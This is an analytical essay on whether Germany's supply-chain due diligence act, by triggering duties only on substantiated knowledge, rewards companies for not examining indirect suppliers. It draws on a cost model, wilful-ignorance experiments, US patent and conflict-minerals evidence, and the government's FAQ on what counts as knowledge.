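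The claim that knowledge brings no benefit is probably the weakest of the five. Löning's warning about import bans and reputations implies that a company can gain by finding a problem before a journalist or a customs officer does. The ILO also told the Bundestag that, according to its analyses, companies that carry out due diligence in their supply chains are more productive and competitive. This doesn't show that due diligence caused the difference, since well-run companies may be both more productive and more likely to carry out due diligence.

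Schönfelder also mentions a legal benefit of looking. Under the CSDDD, a company that has found serious risks deep in its supply chain can use them to justify giving less attention to minor risks at its direct suppliers, which might save it some work. He still expects many companies' first impulse will be to avoid the knowledge.

### A model of the decision

A simple model shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose the boot manufacturer is deciding whether to investigate its leather supply, and it cares only about expected costs. The model uses six quantities:

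- c is the cost of looking.
- p is the chance that there is a violation.
- q is the chance that word of a violation reaches the company anyway.
- R is the cost of acting on a violation once the company knows about it.
- F is the penalty for missing a violation that the company should have known about.
- d is the chance that the authority imposes this penalty when the company has missed a violation.

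A company that looks pays for the search, and also pays to act if there is a violation. Its expected cost is

c + pR

A company that doesn't look pays to act only if there is a violation and word of it arrives. If there is a violation and no word arrives, it risks the penalty. Its expected cost is

pqR + p(1 − q)dF

Looking is cheaper when the first expression is smaller than the second, which simplifies to

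p(1 − q)(dF − R) > c

The term p(1 − q) is the chance that there is a violation the company would never hear about without looking. In that case, looking spares the company an expected penalty of dF but makes it pay R. Looking saves the company money only if the difference, dF − R, multiplied by p(1 − q), exceeds the cost of the search.

Now suppose that looking costs €50,000, the chance of a violation is 10%, the chance of hearing about it anyway is 20%, and acting costs €2 million. The €2 million might cover several years of schooling and family support, higher leather prices and independent monitoring. The expected cost of looking is then €50,000 + 0.1 × €2 million, or €250,000.

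| Rule | Expected cost of not looking | Expected cost of looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for ignorance | €40,000 | €250,000 | Not looking, by €210,000 |
| F = €10 million, d = 0.2 | €200,000 | €250,000 | Not looking, by €50,000 |
| F = €10 million, d = 0.3 | €280,000 | €250,000 | Looking, by €30,000 |

With no penalty for ignorance, looking costs the manufacturer €210,000 more than not looking. The search itself accounts for €50,000 of this, and the other €160,000 is the expected cost of acting on violations the manufacturer would otherwise never have heard about. Cheaper audits therefore don't remove the incentive not to look. Even if the government paid for the search, the manufacturer would still be €160,000 better off without it. The usual complaint about due diligence, by contrast, is that the search itself is too expensive.

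The reward for not looking also grows with the risk. If the chance of a violation were 50% instead of 10%, looking would cost €850,000 more than not looking. For a company that thinks only about its costs, a pure knowledge trigger is therefore least effective where abuse is most likely. A sufficient penalty for ignorance reverses this. With a €10 million penalty and a 30% chance of paying it, the benefit of looking would rise from €30,000 to €350,000 as the chance of a violation rose from 10% to 50%.

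Whether a penalty is large enough depends on how often the authority imposes it. A €10 million penalty makes looking worthwhile only if the chance of paying it is above about 26%. That level is hard to reach because the authority has to discover a violation the company missed, connect it to the company and show that the company should have known about it.

If the penalty is smaller than the cost of acting, even certain enforcement will not make looking worthwhile. For smaller companies, the German bill set maximum fines of €800,000, €500,000 or €100,000, depending on the breach. The DGB told the Bundestag that large companies could treat such sums as a running cost. In the example, acting costs €2 million, so a company would still be better off not looking even if it were certain to be fined €800,000 for missing the violation. For companies with an annual turnover above €400 million, the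 bill allowed fines of up to 2% of turnover, so the maximum was more than €8 million. A company fined €175,000 or more may also lose access to public contracts, which a manufacturer that sells boots to the police might fear more than the fine.

A legislator can also penalise the failure to look, whether or not there was a violation. In the example, the expected penalty would have to exceed €210,000. If BAFA checked one company in five and always noticed a missing search, the fine would have to exceed €1.05 million. This penalty should be easier to enforce than one for a missed violation, because BAFA needs only the company's own records, not evidence of what happened at the tannery.

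Better complaint channels reduce the reward for ignorance, but they don't make looking worthwhile on their own. Without a penalty, looking would cost €50,000 more than waiting even if the company heard about every violation. The children would at least get help in that case, though perhaps later than they should. A knowledge trigger can also reward secrecy, as well as a failure to search. The manufacturer would save an expected €30,000 by hiding its sources well enough to cut its chance of hearing about a violation from 20% to 5%.

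### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a search finds every violation, but real audits miss some, and a company may prefer that. Suppose a search costs the same €50,000 but finds only half of all violations, and that carrying it out protects the company from the penalty even if it misses a violation. With the €10 million penalty and the 30% chance of paying it, a perfect search leaves the manufacturer €30,000 better off than no search. The poor search leaves it €110,000 better off, because it gives the same protection and finds fewer problems to fix. A search that found nothing would leave it €190,000 better off.

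A rule that excuses any company that has looked can therefore encourage companies to look badly instead of not at all. Schönfelder describes companies that send the same questionnaire to large numbers of direct suppliers, asking, for example, whether they respect the ban on child labour. He blames this on the act's focus on direct suppliers. Another possible reason, based on the model, is that a questionnaire produces evidence of effort and seldom brings bad news.

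The model also assumes that looking brings no reputational gain. Suppose instead that a violation costs the manufacturer more if a newspaper reveals it than if the manufacturer finds it first and deals with it quietly. With no legal penalty and a 20% chance of the violation becoming public, looking would be worthwhile only if a revealed violation cost more than €12.5 million in total. With a 50% chance, the threshold would fall to €5 million. A famous shoe brand may well face losses on that scale, but a maker of work boots whose name few consumers recognise probably does not. Reputation is therefore likely to correct the incentive for some companies and leave it largely intact for others.

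Another assumption is that the company acts once it knows. A manager could read a report about the children and do nothing. That would be ordinary disobedience, and an authority that found the report could prove what the company knew. A company willing to take that risk has less reason to avoid knowing than the model implies.

The business associations' best point is that companies may stop buying from the region, an option the model omits. The BDA warned that strict duties would lead companies to "cut and run", and the ILO reported similar worries among its member states in the global South. Suppose the manufacturer could switch to leather from a low-risk country at an extra cost of €150,000. Under a pure knowledge trigger, it would keep its current supplier and not look, at an expected cost of €40,000. If a penalty made looking cheaper than ignorance, staying would cost €250,000, so the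 manufacturer would switch.

If a company leaves, the children might keep working for tanneries that sell to local buyers or to companies the law doesn't cover. Leaving isn't always harmful, and the threat of losing a large customer may persuade a tannery to change. But a law that penalizes companies for not knowing should also give them a reason to stay and improve conditions. Otherwise, some will avoid both finding out about child labor and dealing with tanneries where children work.

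### When liability encourages looking

The economist Steven Shavell (1992) studied a closely related question in accident law in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. He considered someone whose activity may harm others and who can pay to learn how dangerous it is before deciding how careful to be. Under strict liability, this person pays for any harm regardless of fault. Information about the danger shows them when precautions are worth their cost, so they have a reason to buy as much of it as society would want.

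A negligence rule makes people liable only if they were careless, so its effect on their incentive to learn depends on how courts define carelessness. If a court asks only whether a person behaved reasonably given what they actually knew, they can meet the standard easily by knowing little. If it also asks whether they should have obtained the information, it can preserve the incentive to learn. The German trigger resembles the first test, except that an authority applies it instead of a court.

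The model gives the same result. Suppose the manufacturer always had to pay €5 million for the harm to the children, whether or not it knew about them, unless it had found the violation and acted. Not looking would then cost an expected €440,000 and looking €250,000. The company would look, and nobody would have to prove what it knew or should have known. It would take the full cost of the harm into account, which is the feature of strict liability that Shavell's argument relies on.

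This depends on whether victims can trace the harm to the company. If they could do so only a quarter of the time, the expected payment for a missed violation would be €1.25 million, less than the €2 million cost of acting. Looking would then cost the manufacturer €110,000 more than not looking. A quarter may be optimistic when a dealer mixes hides from several tanneries. The German act doesn't create this kind of liability. The Initiative Lieferkettengesetz noted with regret that the final text states that the act gives victims no new basis for claiming damages.

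### When liability discourages looking

Strict liability can also make companies less willing to look for wrongdoing. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) shows how this can happen when companies are liable for crimes their employees commit. Monitoring employees deters some crimes, which reduces the company's expected fines. But it also uncovers past crimes and makes the government more likely to learn of them, which increases expected fines. If the second effect is larger, the company does better by monitoring less, and raising the fine can lead it to monitor even less.

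Unlike in Shavell's case, the search here changes the chance of punishment. Suppose the manufacturer is strictly liable for €10 million for child labour that has already taken place, and nothing it does now can cancel this liability. If it doesn't look and no word of the violation reaches it, it has a 10% chance of having to pay. If it looks, the auditor's report in its files raises that chance to 40%. Looking was already €210,000 more expensive than not looking, and the higher chance of punishment adds €240,000 in expected liability. If the liability were €20 million, this addition would double to €480,000.

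Strict liability therefore encourages a company to look when it can still prevent the harm and the search doesn't make punishment more likely, but discourages looking when the harm has already happened and the search creates evidence. Children have worked at the tannery for years and will go on doing so unless somebody intervenes. An audit could help the manufacturer prevent future harm but also expose it to claims for past harm, and which effect is larger varies by company.

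Monitoring might also make a violation less likely, because a tannery owner who expects an inspection may stop hiring children. The model treats the chance of a violation as fixed and so understates the benefit of looking. This deterrent effect is probably weaker than it is within a company, because the manufacturer cannot dismiss the tannery's managers and may buy only a small share of its leather.

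Arlen considered ways to remove the conflict, including lower penalties for companies that monitor and a rule against the government using what their monitoring reveals. The BDI asked the Bundestag to put a similar limit on evidence in the act, complaining that BAFA could demand the records of voluntary internal investigations and use them against the company. It cited self-incrimination and the rights of the accused, but the request also makes sense as a way to encourage companies to look.

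If BAFA could never use a company's own audit reports, it would lose its best evidence that a company knew about the children and did nothing. A narrower rule could protect a company that finds a violation and promptly acts on it, while letting BAFA use the report against a company that does nothing about it. In the example, this would remove the €240,000 in extra liability for a company that acts. Looking would still cost €210,000 more than not looking, however, because the rule would not increase the cost of not looking.

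## Evidence that people and companies avoid knowledge

The model shows when a company would save money by not investigating, but not whether real companies behave that way. The clearest evidence of avoidance comes from experiments in which people turn down free information about how their choices affect someone else. There is less evidence about companies, and most of it has other possible explanations.

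### The moral wiggle room game

Dana, Weber and Kuang published the best known of these experiments in 2007. Two people play for real money. One, the decider, picks option A or option B, and the other, the recipient, has no say. In the basic version, the decider knows both players' payoffs. A gives the decider $6 and the recipient $1, while B gives each of them $5, so being fair costs the decider $1 and gains the recipient $4. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) reports that 74% of the deciders chose B.

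In the second version, a coin toss determines which of two sets of payoffs applies:

| | Interests conflict | Interests match |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Decider $6, recipient $1 | Decider $6, recipient $5 |
| Option B | Decider $5, recipient $5 | Decider $5, recipient $1 |

The decider knows both columns but not which one is real. Clicking a button reveals it, at no charge.

In the original experiment, 44% of deciders never clicked to reveal the hidden payoffs, according to *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025), a review of the research that followed. When the players' interests conflicted, only 37% of deciders chose the fair option, half the share in the basic version, where everyone could see the payoffs from the start. Every decider in that group who hadn't clicked took the $6. Among those who had clicked, 75% chose the fair option, about the same share as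 in the basic version.

Taking the $6 looks harmless to a decider who hasn't clicked, because the recipient gets $3 on average from either option. The selfish step is the decision not to click, since a decider who clicked and then always picked the better option for the recipient would raise the recipient's average to $5 and give up an average of 50 cents. A purchasing manager who has never asked about the tannery is in a similar position, because reordering the uppers is reasonable given what the manager knows.

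Larson and Capra suspected that people might have skipped the button because clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, or because people tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act. They therefore gave each decider two folders, one that revealed the recipient's payoffs and one that didn't, so that both choices took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Even so, 53% of deciders opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and the share of fair choices fell from 78% in the basic version to 22% when interests conflicted. With only 27 deciders, the percentages are imprecise, but the experiment makes the button an unlikely explanation for the original result.

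*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in variants of the game. On average, 40% avoided information that was easy to get, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it. A similar share of people stayed ignorant in the original experiment, but its 37-point drop in fair choices was unusually large.

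The share of people who stayed ignorant also varied widely between studies, from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies in the meta-analysis for which Grossman and Hua obtained figures. They list experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some involving decisions about donations.

Some people stay ignorant without looking for an excuse. Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of the behaviour. But carelessness can't explain all of it, because people often seek the same kind of information when it wouldn't oblige them to give anything up. They also look more often when information is cheaper or when being fair costs less, as the model would predict for a company.

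### What a laboratory choice cannot show about companies

The boot manufacturer's situation differs from the game, in which one person decides alone, gives up a dollar and is subject to no law. The manufacturer might face €2 million in costs, several people share the decision, and an authority may later ask what they knew. A real search also costs money and may fail to find the children, whereas a player in the game can get the answer with one click.

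The motive also differs. The participants had no fine to fear, and in Larson and Capra's version nobody could find out what they had done, so they seem to have avoided the information mainly to protect their opinion of themselves. A purchasing manager may want to do the same, but usually doesn't keep the money saved by ignorance. The manager may also work alongside compliance staff whose job is to look for problems and who lose nothing personally when they find one. A company could therefore avoid less knowledge than its employees would individually, or more if dividing up the work lets everybody assume that somebody else has checked.

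Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose whether to see the information, and least common when they saw it unless they declined. This finding probably applies to companies too, because a company by default does not know about its indirect suppliers. Nobody at the boot manufacturer has to decide to remain ignorant of the tannery, and the experiments suggest that this makes ignorance easier to accept.

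### Patents that engineers were told not to read

American patent law offers a better test of companies, because it has long allowed higher damages against infringers who knew of the patent. A company that infringes a patent owes damages even if it had never heard of it. A court can increase those damages up to threefold, but in practice only if the infringement was willful, which normally requires that the company knew of the patent before the lawsuit. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik 2021) reports a median award of about $10 million, so having known about a patent could cost a company another $20 million.

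Sandrik collects statements going back more than two decades that companies discourage their engineers from reading patents. The legal scholar Mark Lemley wrote in 2008 that companies and their lawyers tell engineers not to read patents when starting research, and that "virtually everyone" ignores them. In 2009 the head of an American technology industry association told the World Intellectual Property Organization that in-house lawyers had routinely discouraged or even forbidden engineers from reading patents. His members had an interest in lower damages, but the admission also reflected badly on them.

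Lisa Larrimore Ouellette surveyed researchers and found that 37% of those in electronics and software said they had been instructed not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School's summary of her results. Researchers in these industries also worried more about willful infringement than those in biotechnology and chemistry.

Companies have other reasons to ignore patents. Sandrik cites scholars who point out that there are too many patents to check, that their wording is often obscure, and that it may be cheaper to pay damages occasionally than to search every time. These reasons explain why a company wouldn't pay for a search, but not why it would forbid an engineer to read a patent that is free online and might contain useful technical information. An instruction not to read patents is therefore much stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance than a failure to search.

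In *Enhancing Patent Damages*, the legal scholar Dmitry Karshtedt argues that the rule, by requiring actual knowledge, treats companies that try in good faith to find relevant patents worse than companies that don't search at all. Almost the same criticism would apply to the German act.

The Supreme Court changed the test for willfulness in *Halo v. Pulse* (2016). Until then, a patent holder also had to show an objectively high likelihood that the company was infringing a valid patent, so a company with a decent legal defence could often avoid a finding of willfulness whatever it had known. The Court rejected this requirement as too rigid and told judges to look for egregious conduct instead. This made a company's knowledge and intent more important, so one would expect companies to become more wary of learning about patents. Wolters Kluwer's *Willful Blindness and Enhanced Damages* reports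 that some organisations responded by prohibiting their staff from reviewing other people's patents, but gives no figure.

Sandrik examined 260 final decisions on willfulness between 2010 and 2020. Courts found willful infringement in 37.1% of the decisions before *Halo* and 64.9% of those after it. Part of this increase came from juries, which find willfulness far more often than judges do, making 65% of the decisions after the ruling, up from 41% before it. If judges and juries had each kept finding willfulness at their pre-*Halo* rates, this shift alone would have raised the overall rate to about 54%.

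Once a court had found willfulness, it raised the damages in 60.3% of cases before *Halo* and 69.0% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the whole period, only 70 decisions led to higher damages and only 16 to the full tripling. Sandrik concludes that telling engineers to ignore patents is bad advice. Courts never raised damages when they found that the company had acted in good faith, but raised them in 87.5% of cases where it had directly copied the patent. A ban on reading patents can even help the patent holder's case. In 2019 a Texas court let a willfulness claim against the electronics maker HTC proceed because the patent holder alleged that HTC had such a ban, which could amount to willful blindness.

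Her argument may be right about how courts rule but still not persuade a company's lawyers. Most patent cases settle, and the threat of triple damages can raise the price of a settlement even if no court awards them. Her figures also cover only court decisions, so they can't show whether companies avoided reading patents more or less after 2016. The patent evidence does show that a penalty for knowledge can lead companies to ban even free information, which somewhat hinders their own research.

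### Companies that looked and still did not know

The American rule on conflict minerals covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, whose trade has helped to finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies that need these minerals for their products must inquire where the minerals came from and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. In some circumstances they must also investigate the minerals' source and the route they took. They may then report that they couldn't determine the origin.

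Many companies that investigate the source of their minerals report that they cannot determine it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Conflict Minerals* that 63% of the companies that filed reports in 2023 reached a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from. Of the companies that then investigated further, 62% said they could not determine the source. That share was an estimated 67% in 2015 (GAO 2016) and 53% in 2022 (GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report for that year). GAO's related estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the recent rise may not be real, but there is little sign of steady progress over the eight years.

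The rule does not require companies to clean up their supply chains, so these companies could hardly have been avoiding such a duty. Kavanagh explains in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that discovers its purchases supported conflict only has to report it and faces no sanction. Bad publicity is still a reason not to find out. But tracing minerals is hard even for a company that wants to know. GAO names smuggling as an obstacle, especially for gold, and a company several steps removed from the mine depends on what its suppliers tell it.

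A company that tried hard to trace its gold and a company that sent out a form letter can both report that the origin is unknown, so the GAO figures don't distinguish companies that avoided finding out from those that tried and failed. They do show that companies can remain ignorant for years under a rule that requires an inquiry but allows them to report that they don't know. Enforcement has weakened too. Companies still had to file reports by June 2026, but *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, says that relief from enforcement remained in effect for some of the due diligence provisions.

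### German companies before the act

Most larger German companies fell short of the government's expectations in the 2020 survey, before there was any knowledge trigger to respond to. The survey is mainly useful as a reason to read later evidence with caution. A company that doesn't examine its leather supply today may be avoiding knowledge because of the act, or it may be carrying on as before.

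For roughly the same period, 2020 and 2021, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre counted 285 allegations of abuse against 129 companies headquartered in Germany, drawn largely from media and NGO reports (Blankenbach and Wilks, *Beyond tier 1*, 2024).

| Where the alleged abuse happened | Share of allegations |
|---|---|
| The company's own operations | 15% |
| Direct suppliers | 17% |
| Indirect suppliers | 10% |
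| Suppliers, stage not specified | 21% |
| After the product or service had left the company | 37% |

Blankenbach and Wilks take this as a sign that the risk of abuse is often higher beyond direct suppliers, but the figures are less clear. About 138 of the allegations concerned suppliers, and indirect suppliers account for 21% to 65% of those, depending on how many of the unspecified cases involved them. The tally also leaves out abuses that nobody reported or connected with a German company, and the case of the children at the tannery would probably be among them. Blankenbach and Wilks themselves call the recorded cases the tip of the iceberg.

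The tally is more informative about whether news can reach a company that isn't looking for it. Of the allegations about indirect or unspecified suppliers, 43% named an individual supplier, and another 53% gave both the country or region and the right at stake. Once a journalist or an NGO has linked an abuse to a German company, the report usually contains enough for the company to start asking questions. The Centre had also invited the company to respond in 102 of the 285 cases, which makes it harder for those companies to plead ignorance. The weak point is the earlier step of linking the abuse to the company.

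### Firms that left instead of looking

In *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (2025), Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues at the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH) tested how firms reacted when they expected the German act to apply to them. In June 2020 the newspaper *Handelsblatt* had reported on a confidential government paper that would have imposed the duties on companies with at least 500 employees in Germany. The economists compared 330 firms with 500 to 600 employees with 299 firms that had 400 to 499. Firms just above and just below the 500-employee threshold should otherwise have behaved much alike, including during the pandemic, so a difference that appeared only after the leak was probably a response to it.

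Customs records gave the value of each firm's imports by product and country for every half-year of 2019 and 2020. Because the records don't identify foreign suppliers, Koetter and colleagues used risk scores from the data company RepRisk, which rate environmental, social and governance problems in each industry and country from 0 to 100. They treated a score of 50 or more as high risk.

In the six months after the leak, the average value of a high-risk import fell by up to 23% at the larger firms relative to the smaller ones. The estimated fall was about 13% when the analysis didn't account for each firm's usual demand for each product. Most of the change came from firms that stopped importing a product from a risky country. The chance that a firm imported such a product fell by almost 3.5 percentage points, while firms that kept importing did not buy significantly less.

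Koetter and colleagues found no statistically significant fall in the average firm's total high-risk imports. They found a fall of about 19% among firms audited by a Big Four accounting company, but the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak. They suggest that these auditors may have helped their clients adjust quickly.

Leaving a risky country differs from looking away. A company that looks away keeps buying from the tannery and avoids finding out about the children, whereas one that leaves no longer has the tannery in its supply chain and needs to know only that the country and the industry have a bad reputation. Leaving resembles the switch to low-risk leather in the model, which became attractive once staying ignorant was less advantageous. Neither response requires a company to find out what happens at a particular supplier, and neither helps the people who work there.

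Small firms may have had little choice. German firms with fewer than 1,000 employees bought an average of only €375,000 worth of high-risk imports a year, compared with €22 million for larger firms. A customer that buys so little is unlikely to persuade a foreign factory to change how it treats its workers. The study doesn't cover large companies, which might well respond differently. The government later raised the threshold to 1,000 employees, so the firms in the study had reacted to a law that ended up not applying to them.

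The study also provides little evidence about the knowledge trigger. It measures the response to the expected law as a whole, and the goods a firm imports usually come from a seller it has a contract with. The records would presumably list the boot manufacturer's uppers as a Portuguese product and omit the South Asian tannery. Some firms may have replaced a risky import with the same goods from a German wholesaler. That would have made the foreign producer an indirect supplier, for which the act requires much less, and the firm's import records would show only that it had stopped importing.

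### What happened after the act took effect

The German NGOs Germanwatch and Misereor published more recent evidence in *The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026). Germanwatch interviewed 21 experts from trade unions, associations, companies and campaign groups, and drew on public sources and partners' internal reports. Both NGOs want to keep the act strong, and Schufft presents the cases as examples rather than a full assessment, but even a few cases can show that a response is possible.

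Some companies looked harder. A German car parts supplier found through its risk analysis that Nepalese agency workers had paid fees to get their jobs. It reimbursed the workers, negotiated a new contract with the agency and interviewed the next group of workers before and after they travelled. An employee said that without the act the company would probably not have noticed the problem so quickly. However, these workers were in the company's own operations, where the duty to look doesn't depend on prior knowledge.

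Several German energy companies examined the effects of bauxite mining in Guinea, contacted the affected communities and began to plan the restoration of damaged land. Bauxite is the raw material for aluminium, and the companies were connected to the mines only through their supply chains. Their work is harder to reconcile with the idea that companies avoid looking. They worked together in an industry dialogue, which probably spread the cost and made each company less worried about finding a problem it would have to solve alone.

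In other cases the information came from outside the company. Unpaid lorry drivers complained to the large companies whose goods they carried, and the haulage firms then paid them. Smallholders in Honduras told German buyers about violence linked to a palm oil producer, and several buyers stopped using that producer. The complainants had asked for this, so it should not count as the buyers evading their responsibilities. Such cases support the argument that complaints can overcome a company's ignorance, at least when the people affected know who the buyer is and have an organisation supporting them.

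Schufft also cites a much less encouraging review of company reports by the consulting firm Systain. Almost half the companies said they had identified no risks in their own operations or among their direct suppliers, and more than 80% had found no violations among their direct suppliers. A third relied mainly on automated software for their risk analysis. Schufft finds these results hard to believe for large international companies.

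The figures look consistent with the poor searches that the model predicts. But a company can also find nothing because its staff are inexperienced or its software is bad. The figures also cover direct suppliers, so the knowledge trigger can't explain them. If companies search this badly where the law requires it, the lack of a duty to search indirect suppliers may be only part of the problem.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the German trigger. Schufft notes a general lack of scientific research on the act's effects. The most direct evidence is still Schönfelder's remark that companies try to avoid substantiated knowledge, but no figures support it. A proper test would measure whether companies under the trigger examine their indirect suppliers less closely than similar companies that have to do so without being prompted. The annual reports that the act requires would be an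 obvious place to start, but the government wants to abolish them.

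## "Should have known": rules that count what a company could have learned

Proving willful blindness requires evidence of what somebody believed. Under a constructive knowledge rule, the authority only has to show that the company should have known. How much this improves on a rule triggered only by actual knowledge depends on which information the company should have had.

The narrowest "should have known" rule counts information that the company holds but has not read, such as an unopened letter about the tannery. A broader rule also counts information that the company could easily get, for instance by searching the dealer's name online. The broadest rule counts everything a properly organised company would have known. Such a company might ask the Portuguese factory every year where its leather came from, so a boot manufacturer that never asked would still count as knowing the answer.

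A company can get around a rule about information it holds by making sure it doesn't receive bad news. A rule about easily available information is harder to get around, though a company that keeps its suppliers secret makes it less likely that anyone will publish relevant information about them. If the test is what a properly organised company would have known, staying ignorant gains the company nothing in theory. But this test is close to a duty to investigate, and the company may learn only afterwards how much investigation would have been enough.

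### What counts as knowledge in Germany

Under section 9(3) of the German act, a company that has actual indications of a possible violation at an indirect supplier must analyse the risk without undue delay, take appropriate preventive measures towards whoever is causing it, and carry out a plan to prevent, end or minimise the violation. The preventive measures could be inspections, help for the supplier, or an industry initiative that the company has joined.

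The act doesn't explain when a company "has" an indication. The government's FAQ on the CSR in Deutschland website, last revised in November 2025, gives a broad reading in questions 6.13 and 6.14. An indication needs a verifiable core of fact, so opinions and rumours aren't enough. But it counts even if nobody noticed it, as long as it reached the company's sphere of control in a form that staff could readily notice.

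In Germany, a company can have substantiated knowledge of a violation that is less than 50% likely, and the information need not show by itself that anything has happened at a supplier. American courts, by contrast, look for belief in a high probability before they find willful blindness. Solid evidence that one in ten tanneries in a region employs children would fall far below that level for any one tannery, but it could already give a manufacturer substantiated knowledge in Germany.

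The FAQ reduces these principles to whether an employee responsible for due diligence, with average experience and understanding, would think a violation in the supply chain possible. This imaginary employee works for a company whose risk management meets the legal requirements, so a real manufacturer can't defend itself by saying that its one overworked compliance officer had no time to read the post.

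The FAQ also applies the principles of knowledge attribution, adds up what the companies in a corporate group know, and refers to the company's duty to process information efficiently. A company would therefore probably be treated as having the combined knowledge of the finance clerk who has seen the tannery's name and the sustainability officer who has read a charity's report about it. A properly organised company would have given the officer access to the names of known suppliers, and the officer would then have made the connection. The idea is old in German civil law. In 1996 the Federal Court of Justice held that an organisation can count as knowing what its staff would normally have recorded and looked up.

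On its face, the German trigger covers information that the company holds. But using the imaginary employee as the standard brings it much closer to covering what a properly organised company would have known.

### Three messages about the tannery

Suppose a teacher who lives near the tannery emails the manufacturer's general inquiries address, naming the dealer and the tannery and describing two pupils who have left school to work there. The FAQ lists messages to the complaints system as an example of information within a company's control. A general inbox isn't part of that system, but the company controls it just as fully, and somebody could check the names. The manufacturer therefore very probably has substantiated knowledge, even if an intern deletes the email unread. An email that only called the company's leather cruel would lack the core of fact that substantiated knowledge requires.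 An email caught by the spam filter is a harder case, because staff might not readily notice it.

Suppose a large NGO publishes a report on child labour in the tanneries of one district, and the leather trade discusses it for weeks. Media and NGO reports count if they are common knowledge in the industry or if somebody passes them on to the company. On the government's reading, the manufacturer can no longer plead ignorance by showing that nobody at head office had read the report, which was the excuse the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz had worried about in 2021.

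If the report does not name the manufacturer's own tannery, it must at least be possible for the manufacturer to locate the risk in its supply chain with reasonable effort and industry-recognised methods. The more specific the suspicion, the more effort the company must make. Asking the Portuguese factory and the dealer whether any leather comes from the district is surely reasonable. The act requires effort, not success, so the manufacturer may still have complied if the dealer refuses to answer, but it should be able to show that it did more than send one email.

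The last message is an article in a small local-language weekly newspaper about a boy who lost two fingers in a machine at the tannery. Anyone could find it online, but it doesn't count because the industry doesn't know about it and nobody has sent it to the manufacturer. It would count if the dealer forwarded it, and probably also if a subsidiary's buying office in the region had a copy.

The manufacturer could instead pay for a service that scans and translates local newspapers. The article would then fall within its sphere of control and create a duty to act, while a competitor without the subscription would have no such duty. The German standard mostly removes the benefit of ignoring messages and well-known reports, but a company can still gain by not buying the tools that would find obscure ones.

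### Does the company have to search?

Question 6.14 of the FAQ is whether companies must actively research to gain substantiated knowledge. The answer gives no explicit yes or no, but it probably means no. If companies had to search for indications, it would make little sense to require that the indications reach them first. Another answer confirms that the annual risk analysis may be limited to direct suppliers.

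Companies must still do some things that resemble research. The human rights officer must take note of BAFA's guidance under the act. The company must try to trace a reported risk to its own supply chain. It also has to analyse risks at indirect suppliers whenever it must expect those risks to change significantly, for example because it is launching a new product. If the boot manufacturer starts making leather gloves from a new kind of hide, it may have to examine the tanneries behind the gloves, even without a tip-off. The words "must expect" create a should-have-known test, because the duty applies even if the company failed to expect an obvious change.

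One sentence in the FAQ could go much further, because the possible indications it lists include reports of a poor human rights situation in the production region and a supplier operating in a particularly risky sector. Read literally, it might give the boot manufacturer substantiated knowledge about its tanneries as soon as the company knew that it bought leather from South Asia. The knowledge trigger would then work almost like a duty to look wherever risk is high, and the criticism that it rewards ignorance would be much weaker.

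That reading is probably too generous. Nearly every manufacturer has some raw material from a risky sector, so if the sector alone were enough, lawmakers would have had little reason to limit the annual analysis to direct suppliers. The sentence also says only that such facts "may" be indications. A more plausible reading is that a risky sector, a credible report on the region and some sign that the company buys there are enough together. Even this would cover many companies that have never mapped their supply chains. It would not cover a company that doesn't know which part of the world its leather comes from, unless a properly organised company would have known. It seems safe to assume that a properly organised company would know this if leather were its main material.

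BAFA's guidance also advises companies to consider indirect suppliers early, which is sensible because a company that has to act without undue delay can't spend a year working out who its suppliers are. But *Guidances*, BAFA's overview of these publications, describes them as containing both legal requirements and recommendations. The advice to start early is a recommendation, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. A company that follows it is more likely to find indications that trigger legal duties, which gives companies an incentive not to follow it.

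### How much force the guidance has

Neither the FAQ nor BAFA's guidance is law. BAFA will presumably follow its own guidance, but a court would decide for itself what section 9(3) means. A company challenging a fine could reasonably argue that the FAQ goes too far. The act uses the word *Kenntnis*, the ordinary German legal term for knowledge, while the civil code uses *kennen müssen* for facts that a person failed to know through negligence. Lawmakers could have used that expression but left it out, even though the Initiative had asked them to cover "negligently ignorant" companies.

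The government probably has the better argument. The act defines substantiated knowledge by the indications a company has, with no mention of whether anybody is aware of them. A company has the letters in its post room just as it has the boots in its warehouse. The argument is weaker for an NGO report that no employee ever received, however famous, because the company doesn't "have" the report in any ordinary sense. If courts ever narrow the FAQ's reading, they will most likely do so for such reports.

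The government could remove this doubt by issuing a binding regulation on indirect suppliers, which the act allows, but according to the FAQ it has no plans to do so.

### Two American standards

Since 2008, the US federal trafficking statute has allowed victims of trafficking and forced labour to sue anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a venture that they "knew or should have known" was violating the statute. The matching crime of benefiting from forced labour requires knowledge or reckless disregard. Congress thus set a lower standard for damages than for prison, which fits the objection that constructive knowledge is too weak a basis for punishment.

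The best-known attempt to use this claim against buyers at the far end of a supply chain failed. In *Doe v. Apple*, former child miners from the Democratic Republic of Congo and relatives of children who had died sued Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Dell and Tesla, whose products contain cobalt. They argued that the companies knew or should have known how the cobalt was mined. In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case, holding that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through the global supply chain does not amount to taking part in a venture with the people who run the mines. The court based its decision on this point, not on what the companies should have known.

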